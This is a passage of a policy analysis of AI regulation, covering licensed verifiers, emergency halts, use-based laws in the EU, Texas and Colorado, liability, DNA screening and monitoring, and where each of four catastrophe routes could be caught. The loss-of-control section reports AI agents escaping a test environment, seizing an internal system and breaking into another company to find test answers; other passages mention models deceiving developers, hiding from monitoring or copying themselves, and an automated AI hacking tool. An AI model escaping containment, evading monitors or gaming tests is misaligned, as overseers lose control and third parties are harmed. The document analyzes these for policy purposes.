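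King expects competition to keep verifiers honest, because no developer will want one that is known to be slow or incompetent. But a developer may find it hard to tell a slow verifier from a thorough one, and has little reason to prefer the thorough one. The stronger safeguard is that a verifier can lose its license if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives it a reason to document the problems it finds. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim can show willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

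ARI proposes keeping the government as the main examiner, with a standing team for each company like those the Federal Reserve assigns to the largest banks. Private verifiers would help only once there were enough qualified ones. Developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, teams would rotate, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one client. That share can't be very low, because if there were only five covered companies of equal size, even a verifier that worked for all of them would get 20 percent of its income from each.

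Government examiners can also grow too close to the companies they watch, or want to work for them later. ARI would restrict both kinds of examiner from taking such jobs. Hiring may be a bigger difficulty, since the government would compete with the developers for the same few people. ARI suggests using the special pay powers of a national laboratory to recruit them.

### Stopping a company in an emergency

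Both federal plans would give officials a lawful way to do what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, during which the company could get a hearing before the department. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

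Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could not take ordinary objections to a judge until the order against it became final. Anthropic's models were off the market for 19 days, and an order that short could end before a court considered whether it was justified, unless the company argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. Under ARI's version, an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm to do so.

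In return, the FRONTIER Act would benefit companies by making its procedure the only way for any part of the government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to explain an order in writing and state what the company must do to end it, which they did not do publicly in June. They might get around this by giving another reason for a restriction, such as keeping a model away from foreign buyers.

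### New companies and foreign ones

Spending thresholds protect new companies better than most alternatives, because a startup knows when it is approaching $1 billion. But compliance costs fall most heavily on companies just above the threshold. If the framework, audit and paperwork cost $5 million a year, that would be 1.5 percent of annual AI spending for a company that had just reached the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier, and about 0.03 percent for Alder. The newly qualified company would also have only 90 days to produce a framework. Neither burden looks large enough to keep a company with that much money out of the market. Requiring a license before each release, with an uncertain wait, could do more harm.

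Foreign developers are harder to regulate. The FRONTIER Act applies to companies in "interstate or foreign commerce", which in American law means trade among the states or between the United States and other countries. Larch's payments to engineers in its own country's capital may not be part of that trade, so it could dispute whether its spending counts. If it lost, it could ignore the fine, because it has no American office or bank account to seize. An emergency order couldn't recall its published weights either.

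California and the federal government have more influence over foreign companies that sell to Americans through a website or a cloud provider than over those that give their models away, because the sellers could lose their American business. This creates a perverse incentive, since a developer that sells access to a closed model has to comply but could often avoid doing so by giving the model away.

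Larch's American users might have more to worry about, because the FRONTIER Act counts the original training run toward a modified model's computing power. On one reading, an Ohio startup that downloads Larch's model and spends $50,000 adapting it has therefore trained a frontier model and must publish a safety report before releasing it. The EU's one-third test for modified models avoids this.

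## Regulating uses and conduct

The US government can't make Larch pay a fine or take back the weights it has published. But an Ohio bank that uses Larch's model to reject loan applicants is based in the United States, where it is licensed and regulated. A rule on lending decisions applies to the bank whichever model it uses.

"Regulating use" can mean at least four things:

- Sector rules set conditions on AI in areas such as hiring, credit and medicine.
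- Bans on harmful acts apply whatever tool someone used. The Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake product reviews covers human writers as well as language models.
- Liability makes somebody pay after harm has occurred.
- Limits on developers' conduct restrict what a company does in its own laboratory, such as letting AI systems design their successors.

People who want to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology usually mean sector rules, bans and liability. Many of them would oppose limits on developers' conduct, because these restrict AI development.

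### Why supporters prefer rules on use

The main argument for regulating uses is that the harm a general-purpose model can do depends on what someone does with it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that the same model might write a story unsuitable for children, draft a legal document that exposes a client's secrets, or introduce security holes into code. A rule on the model can only use what these applications share, such as training compute, so Wang and colleagues expect it to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

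Regulating one technology also encourages people to switch to another. EU law on genetically modified crops targets plants altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that the resulting crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones.

Much of the law needed to regulate uses of AI may already exist. Tech Policy Press cites HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law, which protects patients' data in AI tools that nobody had imagined when Congress passed it. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI startups, compares AI to a hammer, since the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but does not specially regulate making hammers. The comparison works for fraud and fake reviews but less well for dangerous tools, since governments do regulate how companies make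 explosives, cars and medicines.

Laws that target an act still have to define it, which can be hard. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, nearly all American states prohibit nonconsensual intimate deepfakes, but federal courts blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws could also suppress parody and satire.

### The EU's high-risk rules

Most duties in the AI Act depend on how AI is used, though at the frontier the Act is best known for its training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It treats some uses as "high-risk". For stand-alone systems, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists fields including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The high-risk rules also cover AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

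Suppose a bank in Lyon buys software that scores loan applicants. The supplier, which the Act calls the provider, must manage the system's risks, check that its training data is suitable, document how it works and build in automatic logging. The system must be accurate and secure, and a person must be able to oversee it. The bank, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow the supplier's instructions, assign a trained person to supervise the system and keep the logs for at least six months. If the bank substantially modifies the software, it takes on the provider's duties.

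None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed them to December 2, 2027. The date for AI inside regulated products is now August 2, 2028. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could comply. That is a fair reason for delay, but it also shows that rules on use need nearly as much technical groundwork as rules on models.

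The amendments strengthened some parts of the Act. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), new bans on AI systems for intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material were due to apply from December 2, 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that companies have a broader legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. A bank, for example, needs such data because it can't tell whether its software rejects members of a minority more often unless it knows who belongs to that minority.

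### A job advertisement in Texas

American states have tried similar rules, and a Texas bill shows how many decisions they can cover. The first version of the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, HB 1709, covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision". That meant any decision with a material or similarly significant effect on someone's access to, or the cost or terms of, a listed service or opportunity, including jobs, housing, insurance, health care and transportation. A company that used such a system would have needed a risk management policy, a yearly impact assessment and a new assessment within 90 days of any substantial change to the system.

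Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a small business that posts a job opening on social media, where the network's software chooses who sees it. People who never see the post are unlikely to apply, so the software arguably affects their access to a job. The business might therefore have to write an impact assessment. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the same could be true if it used a language model to help write the job description.

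HB 1709 was narrower than the example suggests because it exempted small businesses, as the federal government defines them. A bigger employer is a better test. Suppose a hospital chain with 8,000 employees advertises for a nurse, receives 400 applications, uses software to pick 20 and has a manager choose one.

HB 1709 counted software as a substantial factor only if it carried more weight than anything else in the decision. The advertising software carries almost no weight in deciding whom to hire, where the manager's judgment probably carries the most, but it carries nearly all the weight if choosing who sees the post is a separate decision. The bill didn't say what counted as a separate decision, so the chain's lawyers would probably have advised it to assess every tool.

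The assessment would have had to describe the network's data, performance and known limitations, as far as the chain could reasonably determine them. But the network changes its software constantly, so the chain might never know when the 90 days had started.

HB 1709 protected "consumers" but excluded anyone acting in an "employment context" from that term, even though jobs were on its list. A court would have had to decide whether the bill protected job applicants.

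Lawmakers dropped this approach. The act returned as a new bill in March 2025, and the governor signed it in June, according to the Digital Policy Alert timeline. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), HB 149, kept the name but has no category of consequential decisions. It mainly bans developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as intentionally discriminating unlawfully or intentionally encouraging suicide, violence or crime. Unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent to discriminate.

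Under HB 149, only the attorney general can sue, and a company first gets 60 days to fix the problem. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a fixable violation and up to $200,000 for one that can't be fixed. A developer isn't liable if someone else uses its system for a banned purpose.

HB 149 is cheap to comply with because it requires little of companies that don't intend harm. The hospital chain can now advertise without an assessment. But if its sorting software unintentionally rejects older nurses, the act doesn't apply, and the nurses have to rely on earlier employment law.

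### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed the first broad American law of this kind in May 2024. It required risk management programs, impact assessments and reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The law never took effect. Its start date had been delayed to June 30, 2026, but *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (Goodwin, 2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, which the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's delay also reflected.

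The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers software that processes personal data and "materially influences" decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public services. The software must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people. The law excludes advertising and explicitly protects job applicants.

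If the hospital chain hires in Colorado, it will have to tell applicants that it uses sorting software, though a prominent link will be enough. When it rejects someone, it will have 30 days to explain the software's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask the chain to correct false data and have a person reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to overrule the software and may not simply defer to it.

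These duties avoid a problem in the 2024 law because a company can explain a decision without settling which definition of fairness is right. Curl and Rozenshtein cite at least 21 mathematical definitions, many of which no system can satisfy at the same time.

The new law's weakness is enforcement. Only the attorney general can enforce its notice and review duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature set aside $46,190 for this work, enough for 0.4 of a full-time employee. Applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the explanations may give them evidence. The law is set to take effect on January 1, 2027, but a pending lawsuit by xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

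The nurse's job shows how much the four laws differ:

| Law | Software that chooses who sees the advertisement | Software that ranks applicants | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 1709 | Arguably covered | Covered if it outweighs every other factor | Abandoned |
| Texas HB 149 | Illegal only with intent to discriminate | Illegal only with intent to discriminate | In force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Excluded | Notice, explanation and human review | Starts January 2027 |
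| EU AI Act | High-risk if it targets job advertisements | High-risk | Starts December 2027 |

### Paying after the harm

Liability does not require a list of regulated uses, because a court looks at what happened, so it suits harms nobody predicted. Deciding who pays is difficult when several companies have worked on a system.

Suppose a startup fine-tunes Alder's model to advise patients, a clinic buys the result, and the system gives fatal advice. The patient's family sues all three. Under American product law, a company that supplies a part is usually liable only if the part was defective or the company played a substantial role in building the final product. That rule works only if a court can tell the part from the product. Wang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning changes the model, so experts would have to work out which company's training caused the bad advice. They also note that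 courts hesitate to hold makers of general tools liable for harm the makers could not foresee, just as telephone companies aren't liable for crimes people plan by phone.

If a decision influenced by software breaks state discrimination law, Colorado's new law requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the company that used the software. The developer is liable only if its customer used the system as intended. Neither can use a contract to shift its loss to the other, so a large supplier can't make a small customer accept all the risk.

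Liability can't handle catastrophes, because a developer can't lose more than it has. If a developer worth $20 billion has a system with a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage, the expected harm is $5 billion, and spending up to that amount on prevention would be worthwhile for society. But the developer's expected loss in court is $200 million, so it has reason to spend only 4 percent as much. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, though no insurer is likely to cover the full $500 billion.

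### What the user can't see

Some of the most serious dangers arise before anyone uses a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model that learns to deceive people will probably learn this during training, and that its users will have little chance of noticing. The hospital chain has no access to Alder's training records, so its impact assessment could only repeat what Alder said. A rule on proper use also doesn't help a user whose AI system is blackmailing them.

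Regulating AI by sector leaves a similar gap. The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* objects to leaving airline AI to airline regulators and medical AI to medical ones, because no regulator would then be responsible for misuse that crosses sectors or for systems that escape control.

Wang and colleagues accept part of this. They would allow rules based on technical measures as a last resort, but only if rules on use are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and due to the technology, and the benefits of the rule exceed its harms. A developer's loss of control over AI it runs internally meets the first condition, since no outside user is involved. People disagree about how plausible this danger is, although the escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 makes it harder to dismiss. Whether the benefits exceed the harms depends on what the rule requires, and mandatory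 testing meets this condition more easily than a ban.

A paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, accepts that rules on use can work but argues that no country can control frontier development, because many countries pursue it, researchers publish their methods and companies sell the computing power. This is a good argument against expecting one country's law to prevent an AI capability from being developed anywhere. It is a weaker argument against safety duties for companies operating in that country, because those duties can reduce accidents there whatever other countries do.

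### Banning AI that improves AI

Some lawmakers want to restrict the conduct that worries them most, AI self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned a Human Control Over AI Act that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). The act would carry criminal penalties. Representative Casar's proposed "skinny bill" also targets self-improving AI.

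Both would need a definition that leaves ordinary coding assistants legal. But if a ban covers only agents that work without human approval, a company can comply by hiring someone to click "approve".

It may be easier to regulate particular decisions. A law could forbid AI systems from starting a training run above a set size, or changing how their successors are monitored, unless a named person has reviewed and approved it. Inspectors could check the developer's computing records for large runs that lack an approval. They would need access to the company, because a cloud operator sees the same pattern of activity whether a person or an AI system started the run. The rule would also slow useful research, since AI systems that improve language models can improve medical models too.

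Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan would start by having the National Institute of Standards and Technology track how far AI can improve itself, under their Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. Whitesides's office describes the bill as a response to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The bill wouldn't prohibit anything, but its data would help Congress write a definition that courts could apply.

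### Checks on DNA orders

A law can also regulate the outside supplies that a dangerous project needs. Someone who gets advice on a biological weapon from a model still needs materials, which may include synthetic DNA that companies make to order. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins, checks who the customer is, and has staff review any match before the order ships.

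The screening company checks the order and the buyer, and doesn't need to know whether a model advised the buyer, or which one. The check therefore works just as well when the buyer used an open-weight model at home.

Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders voluntarily. American policy has relied on guidance and on conditions for research grants. A 2024 federal framework told researchers with federal money to buy only from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Grant conditions don't bind privately funded buyers. Suppliers that skip screening also save money, and a law covering every supplier would remove that advantage.

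Screening orders need not cost much. If a supplier receives 10,000 orders a month, flags 1 percent and spends half an hour reviewing each flagged order, the work takes 50 hours, or about a third of one person's time. The screening software does need regular updates. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that screening programs missed many of them. They worked with the programs' makers on a fix.

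### Identity checks and monitoring

Companies that run models for customers can check who those customers are. A developer might let anyone ask for help with homework but require proof of a laboratory job before its model gives detailed help with viruses. The developer then knows who opened the account, but someone else may be using it. Ansari points out that identity checks work better for the few customers who rent clusters for weeks than for the many who send small automated requests, and one person can spread those requests over many accounts.

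None of the frontier laws described so far requires developers to verify their ordinary users, and the 2024 proposal on cloud customers never took effect.

Monitoring software scans customers' questions and the answers they receive as they pass through the service, blocks some and flags others for staff. This is difficult because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 come from people seriously seeking a weapon. A filter that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest would produce 95 real alarms and about 100,000 false ones. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take more than 1,000 people working full-time. If a slower, more careful program could dismiss 99 percent of the false alarms, ten or eleven people could review the rest.

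Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use, and found that 15 already had working commercial components. A second rater scored seven of them and gave five the same rating. But that readiness assumes the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. None of the 20 was adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

The law requires little monitoring for attacks so far. The AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems from December 2027, but these are meant for tracing decisions about loans or jobs, and nobody has to search them for signs of an attack. State law may require a frontier developer to do the monitoring it promises in its safety framework.

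| Control | What it observes | What the law requires | If the user runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | The sequence and the buyer | Mostly guidance and grant conditions in the US | Still works |
| Identity checks | The account holder | No general duty for model developers in the frontier laws | No account to check |
| Monitoring | Questions, answers and patterns of use | Logs for high-risk uses in the EU from December 2027 | No company sees the conversation |

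Identity checks and monitoring don't work for open-weight models because both depend on a company controlling the user's access to the model. If someone runs the model on rented chips, the company renting them out usually sees only the customer's account and bill, not how the model is used. If users run the model on their own computers, no company can check their identity or monitor their use, and they can remove the model's own filters by fine-tuning it.

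### Who pays for rules on use

Rules on use can cover every large employer, bank and hospital, far more organizations than the perhaps dozen rich companies subject to rules on frontier developers. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, a total of 5 to 9 percent of the system's price. Complying with the final Act probably costs more, because legislators added duties during the negotiations.

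The Commission also expected businesses that use these systems to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. If that cost were the same for everyone, it would come to €12.50 to €20 per application for an employer with 400 applicants a year and at most 20 cents for one with 40,000. Small users would therefore have the most reason to stop using the software, or to keep using it and ignore the rules.

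Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that paperwork pushes decisions about AI up to senior managers, when much of the benefit of a new general-purpose technology comes from ordinary staff trying things out. No cost estimate includes this effect. It is a strong objection to HB 1709, which would have required an assessment before anyone knew whether a tool was worth keeping, but a weaker one to Colorado's law, whose main duties start when a company uses software to decide something important about a person.

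Light rules shift the burden to other people. If faulty software rejects a job applicant, she loses the job and may never learn why, and Texas' HB 149 doesn't require anyone to tell her. Monitoring has a similar hidden burden, because the developer pays for the reviewers but millions of harmless users give up some privacy. DNA screening spreads its costs most evenly, since suppliers can add a small charge to every order.

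## Four routes to catastrophe and where each could be seen and stopped

A DNA supplier that screens its orders might catch someone building a virus, but the screening won't reveal that a developer has lost control of its AI agents. To compare the targets fairly, we need to ask, for each of the four disasters and each target, when officials would first have reason to worry and what they could do about it.

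### A small group and a biological weapon

The group has to choose a model, get advice from it over weeks or months, obtain materials and do the laboratory work. None of this takes many chips, a large building or a new training run, so rules on those things would not alert officials. Company rules bind the developer, but its incident reports would come after the harm. The remaining options are to test the model's abilities, control the group's account and check its purchases.

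If the group uses a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers, a long project gives the developer several chances to notice. If a filter catches only 30 percent of dangerous conversations and the group has ten of them, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent, assuming each catch is independent. In practice the chance is lower, because a group that finds wording the filter misses can use it again. Still, an alarm lets the developer close the account and call the police before the group has made anything.

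If the group downloads an open-weight model instead, the chance of an alarm is zero. Officials may still get some warning, because closed models tend to gain an ability first, but the lead can be short. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, performed competitively on structured cybersecurity tasks against Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models, released only about two months earlier, though it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. The lag in biology may be longer. Either way, a worrying test result on a leading closed model gives some months' notice of what anyone will be able to download. Legislatures rarely pass a law in that time, so DNA screening has to be in place already.

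The coverage of that screening matters more than its accuracy. If suppliers with 80 percent of the market screen their orders and catch 90 percent of the dangerous ones, a group that picks a supplier at random has a 72 percent chance of being caught, but a group that deliberately chooses a supplier that doesn't screen has none. Catching 99 percent of dangerous orders would raise the chance of catching the group that picks at random to 79 percent, but it wouldn't help catch the group that avoids screening.

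Capability tests therefore give the earliest warning, but they don't show who might misuse the model. The DNA supplier can stop the group whichever model it used, and the developer of a hosted model may be able to stop it sooner. If the group uses an open-weight model and doesn't have to buy anything from a supplier that checks orders, officials may learn of the project only when people fall ill. The remaining defenses would then be medical, such as detecting an outbreak quickly and having vaccines and protective equipment ready.

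### A mass cyberattack

A version of this disaster has begun, so far without the catastrophic damage. ARTEX is a free program that directs a team of AI agents to break into computer networks. The user connects it to any language model, and the FBI says it can complete a break-in within a few hours (Cox, 2026, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*). The FBI says its misuse began in August 2026 (Stanton, 2026, *What is ARTEX?*). Its targets have included hospitals, banks, telecommunications firms and governments.

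On October 8 ARTEX's author took the code down and condemned the attacks. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 web pages for controlling the program between June and late November, and that 7,596 of them first appeared after the removal. The count overstates the number of attackers, because many of the pages belong to security researchers and a page that moves to a new address is counted twice. It also can't show whether the removal had any effect, since news of the attacks was drawing attention to the program at the same time, but it does show that the removal came too late to contain the program.

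Rules on chips, construction and training compute don't help here either, since attackers can use existing models. Companies that rent out servers could do slightly more. Every copy of ARTEX displays the same icon, which the researchers used to find the control pages, and a hosting company could do the same. But half of the pages were reachable for eight days or less, an attacker can change the icon, and shutting down every page would disrupt the researchers as well.

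The companies that run the models may struggle to stop the attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on November 24, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), that attackers were pairing these programs with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers (covered in Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Developers have no account to close when attackers use an open model. They can close a reseller's account, but they may see a single customer where there are hundreds, and the reseller can open another account. The requests may also become less revealing. Anthropic found that the techniques people ask for currently distinguish its highest-risk users, but it expects the software they build around the model to matter more in future.

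Capability tests have a different weakness. The NCSC says the vulnerabilities under attack are not new and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. The tools made ordinary attacks cheaper and faster, and a test that checks only whether a model can do something dangerous will miss that. A law that restricted only models with extraordinary hacking skills might therefore not have covered the models used in these attacks.

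In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months, but the attacks themselves were harder to spot. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), on November 3 experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the number of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks and dated it to September. The FBI published its advisory on ARTEX on November 13, about three months after the misuse began.

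Reporting deadlines can't close that gap. An attacker who needed four hours per break-in could complete 18 in a row before a 72-hour deadline expired. A report can help later victims, but the current victim has to stop the attack on its own. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on December 5, therefore consists of advice to defenders. For example, it recommends that systems automatically cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, with staff reviewing these actions afterward. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the bureau announced no arrests and named no culprits.

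Tests of models gave the earliest warning. A developer can stop attackers who use its hosted model, at least until they find another, but only the victims' own defenses work against attackers who use an open model. The NCSC thinks that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that the attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect.

That judgment assumes that attackers keep using known weaknesses. On December 1 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which evaluates models for the government, even though the testers had planted no flaw in it. If attackers come to depend on finding unknown flaws, and only the best closed models can find them at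 scale, the few companies that host those models could stop the worst attacks. Rules on those companies would then matter more than they do now, until open models caught up.

### A developer loses control of its own model

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never intended to release, could break into computers. It had switched off the safeguards that block hacking for ordinary customers, to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that agents running on these models had left the test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

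The break-in had a long prelude, which OpenAI later set out in a technical report:

- **May 26:** Around this date an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A security alert led staff to agents misbehaving in a hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- **July 5:** After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They took it offline and made repairs.
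- **July 7:** The tests resumed.
- **July 8:** Agents reached the internet by another route.
- **July 11 to 13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **July 19 and 20:** A new alert led OpenAI to the connection with Hugging Face, which had announced the break-in on July 16.

Officials monitoring chips, data centers or electricity would have noticed nothing, because OpenAI's use of them was normal. A rule applied at release would also have failed. In late June the government was vetting customers for the GPT-5.6 models, but most of the damage came from the prototype, which was for internal use. If the law covered internal models, officials could have learned that the prototype existed from a notice based on training compute, but not that its agents were misbehaving.

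Capability tests are the weakest safeguard in this case, because the accident happened during one. A law that requires OpenAI to measure its models' hacking skills should therefore also set standards for containing the tests.

The warnings appeared inside the company. If the law had required the company to report the June 27 alert within 72 hours, officials would have known about it by June 30, 11 days before the break-in began. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 12, during the break-in. If the deadlines had run from the discovery on July 5, they would have fallen on July 8 and July 20.

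State laws generally require a report only after actual harm, so getting that report would have taken a better trigger. The trigger also couldn't depend on the company's judgment of the event's seriousness, because the staff on call had just decided it wasn't serious enough to stop the test. A rule could instead require a report whenever an agent obtains access that nobody gave it, which an auditor can check in the logs.

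By June 30 officials might still have lacked grounds to intervene, since an internal alert would hardly meet the test for an emergency halt in ARI's plan. Another part of the plan would probably have helped more. It would require each developer's safety framework to state in advance when the developer will stop work, and work would stay stopped until any dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate had been settled. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that its agents had taken over an internal system. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. A required outside review might have found otherwise, though it would have delayed the restart.

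Another, cheaper remedy would be a law requiring developers to monitor internal agents at least as closely as they monitor customers, using tools they already have. OpenAI concluded that the monitoring it runs on its commercial products would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and that the company reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. When staff tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, safety filters blocked them because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So they ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines.

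Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported on July 20 that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. The next day OpenAI said that its own closed models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. A ban would not have prevented the attack, and it might have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used to investigate. This is one case, and it doesn't answer the worry about open models and biological weapons, but it is a reason against a ban.

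Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. The AI Security Institute also had an incident. UKTN (2026) quotes its conclusion that harm may come from capable agents in internal research as well as from people who misuse public models.

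Company rules thus offer the earliest warning of this disaster, and the company is best placed to stop it, under an official order if necessary. But the July incident was a mild version, because the agents were pursuing a test score and OpenAI could shut them down once it understood what was happening. If a model could hide from its developer's monitoring, or copy itself to machines elsewhere, the company's logs would no longer be the best source of warning. Victims and the operators of those other machines would notice first, and stopping the model would require finding every copy.

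### A frontier model trained outside the rules

Training an unauthorized model does no damage by itself, but it could lead to one of the other disasters in a place where no official can demand tests or reports. Before that, the project has to pass through several physical stages.

Suppose a firm in a country with no AI law wants to match Alder, the hypothetical company whose model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. With 50,000 Nvidia H100s running at 35 percent of peak speed, training would take 198 days and need about 75 megawatts. If the firm first has to build the data center, which usually takes a year or more, outsiders would have at least a year and a half after construction starts to notice and respond before the model is finished.

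Satellite images would probably show the site early, but a 75-megawatt data center is no longer unusual, so officials would also need chip sales records, company records and intelligence to learn its purpose. Smuggling makes the sales records less informative. CNAS estimates that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, nearly three times as many as this firm would need.

Officials' options after the warning depend on who makes and owns the chips. An exporting country can refuse a license before delivery, and a cloud operator can cut off a customer halfway through the run if the operator's government wants it to. Once the firm owns the chips, Washington can only deny it more of them. Even that wouldn't work against a state that makes its own chips. Without an agreement between governments, the rest of the world would have to prepare for the finished model.

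Construction gives the earliest warning, and chip controls are the most likely to stop or at least slow the project. Both the warning and the controls depend on frontier training needing tens of thousands of chips. If distillation or better methods cut the requirement to a tenth, the firm would need 5,000 chips and 7.5 megawatts. That is well below every power limit in the bills described earlier, and the chips would fit into part of an ordinary data center. Officials would probably not learn of the model until somebody used it.

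### The targets side by side

In the table, "early" means a rule on the target would give officials reason to suspect this particular disaster while there was still time to prevent it. "Late" means they would have reason to suspect it only once the attack or the loss of control was under way, or the unauthorized model was finished.

| Target | Biological weapon | Mass cyberattack | Developer loses control | Training outside the rules |
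|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Early |
| Data centers and rented computing | Not at all | Late | Late | Early |
| Electricity and construction | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Early |
| Training compute | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
| Abilities of models | Early | Early | Late | Late |
| Frontier companies | Late | Late | Early | Not at all |
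| Uses and conduct | Early | Late | Late | Not at all |
| *Who can stop it* | DNA suppliers; the developer of a hosted model | The developer of a hosted model; otherwise only the victims | The developer, on its own or under an official order | Chip exporters and cloud operators; nobody if a state makes its own chips |

A compute threshold can give officials months of notice, so its supporters would object to the row on training compute. But officials would get the same notice for every harmless model of that size, so it gives them no reason to suspect anything. Findings from the resulting tests and audits count under abilities and companies. Even ARI, whose plan uses a compute threshold, wants the regulator to eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

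The "late" rating for abilities under loss of control is also open to dispute, since earlier tests had arguably given enough warning by showing how well OpenAI's models could hack. Those tests showed that the models could break out, but whether they would depended on the test environment, the monitoring and the decision to let the run continue. Only a rule on the company would cover those three things.

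The table's "early" rating for chips is right for legal sales, where officials see the application before anything ships, but it is arguably too generous for smuggling. Prosecutors have sometimes announced smuggling cases months after the last shipment, and by then the chips may have finished a training run. The rating would be accurate for smuggled chips only if location checks covered most chips in use.

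Uses and conduct are rated "early" against biological weapons almost entirely because of DNA screening, which American law mostly leaves voluntary. Without screening, the rating would still be "early" for hosted models, because of monitoring, but "not at all" for open ones.

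## Laws and treaties that combine several targets

No single target gives early warning of all four disasters, which is the main reason to regulate several at once. A law can link these targets as filters, conditions or cross-checks.

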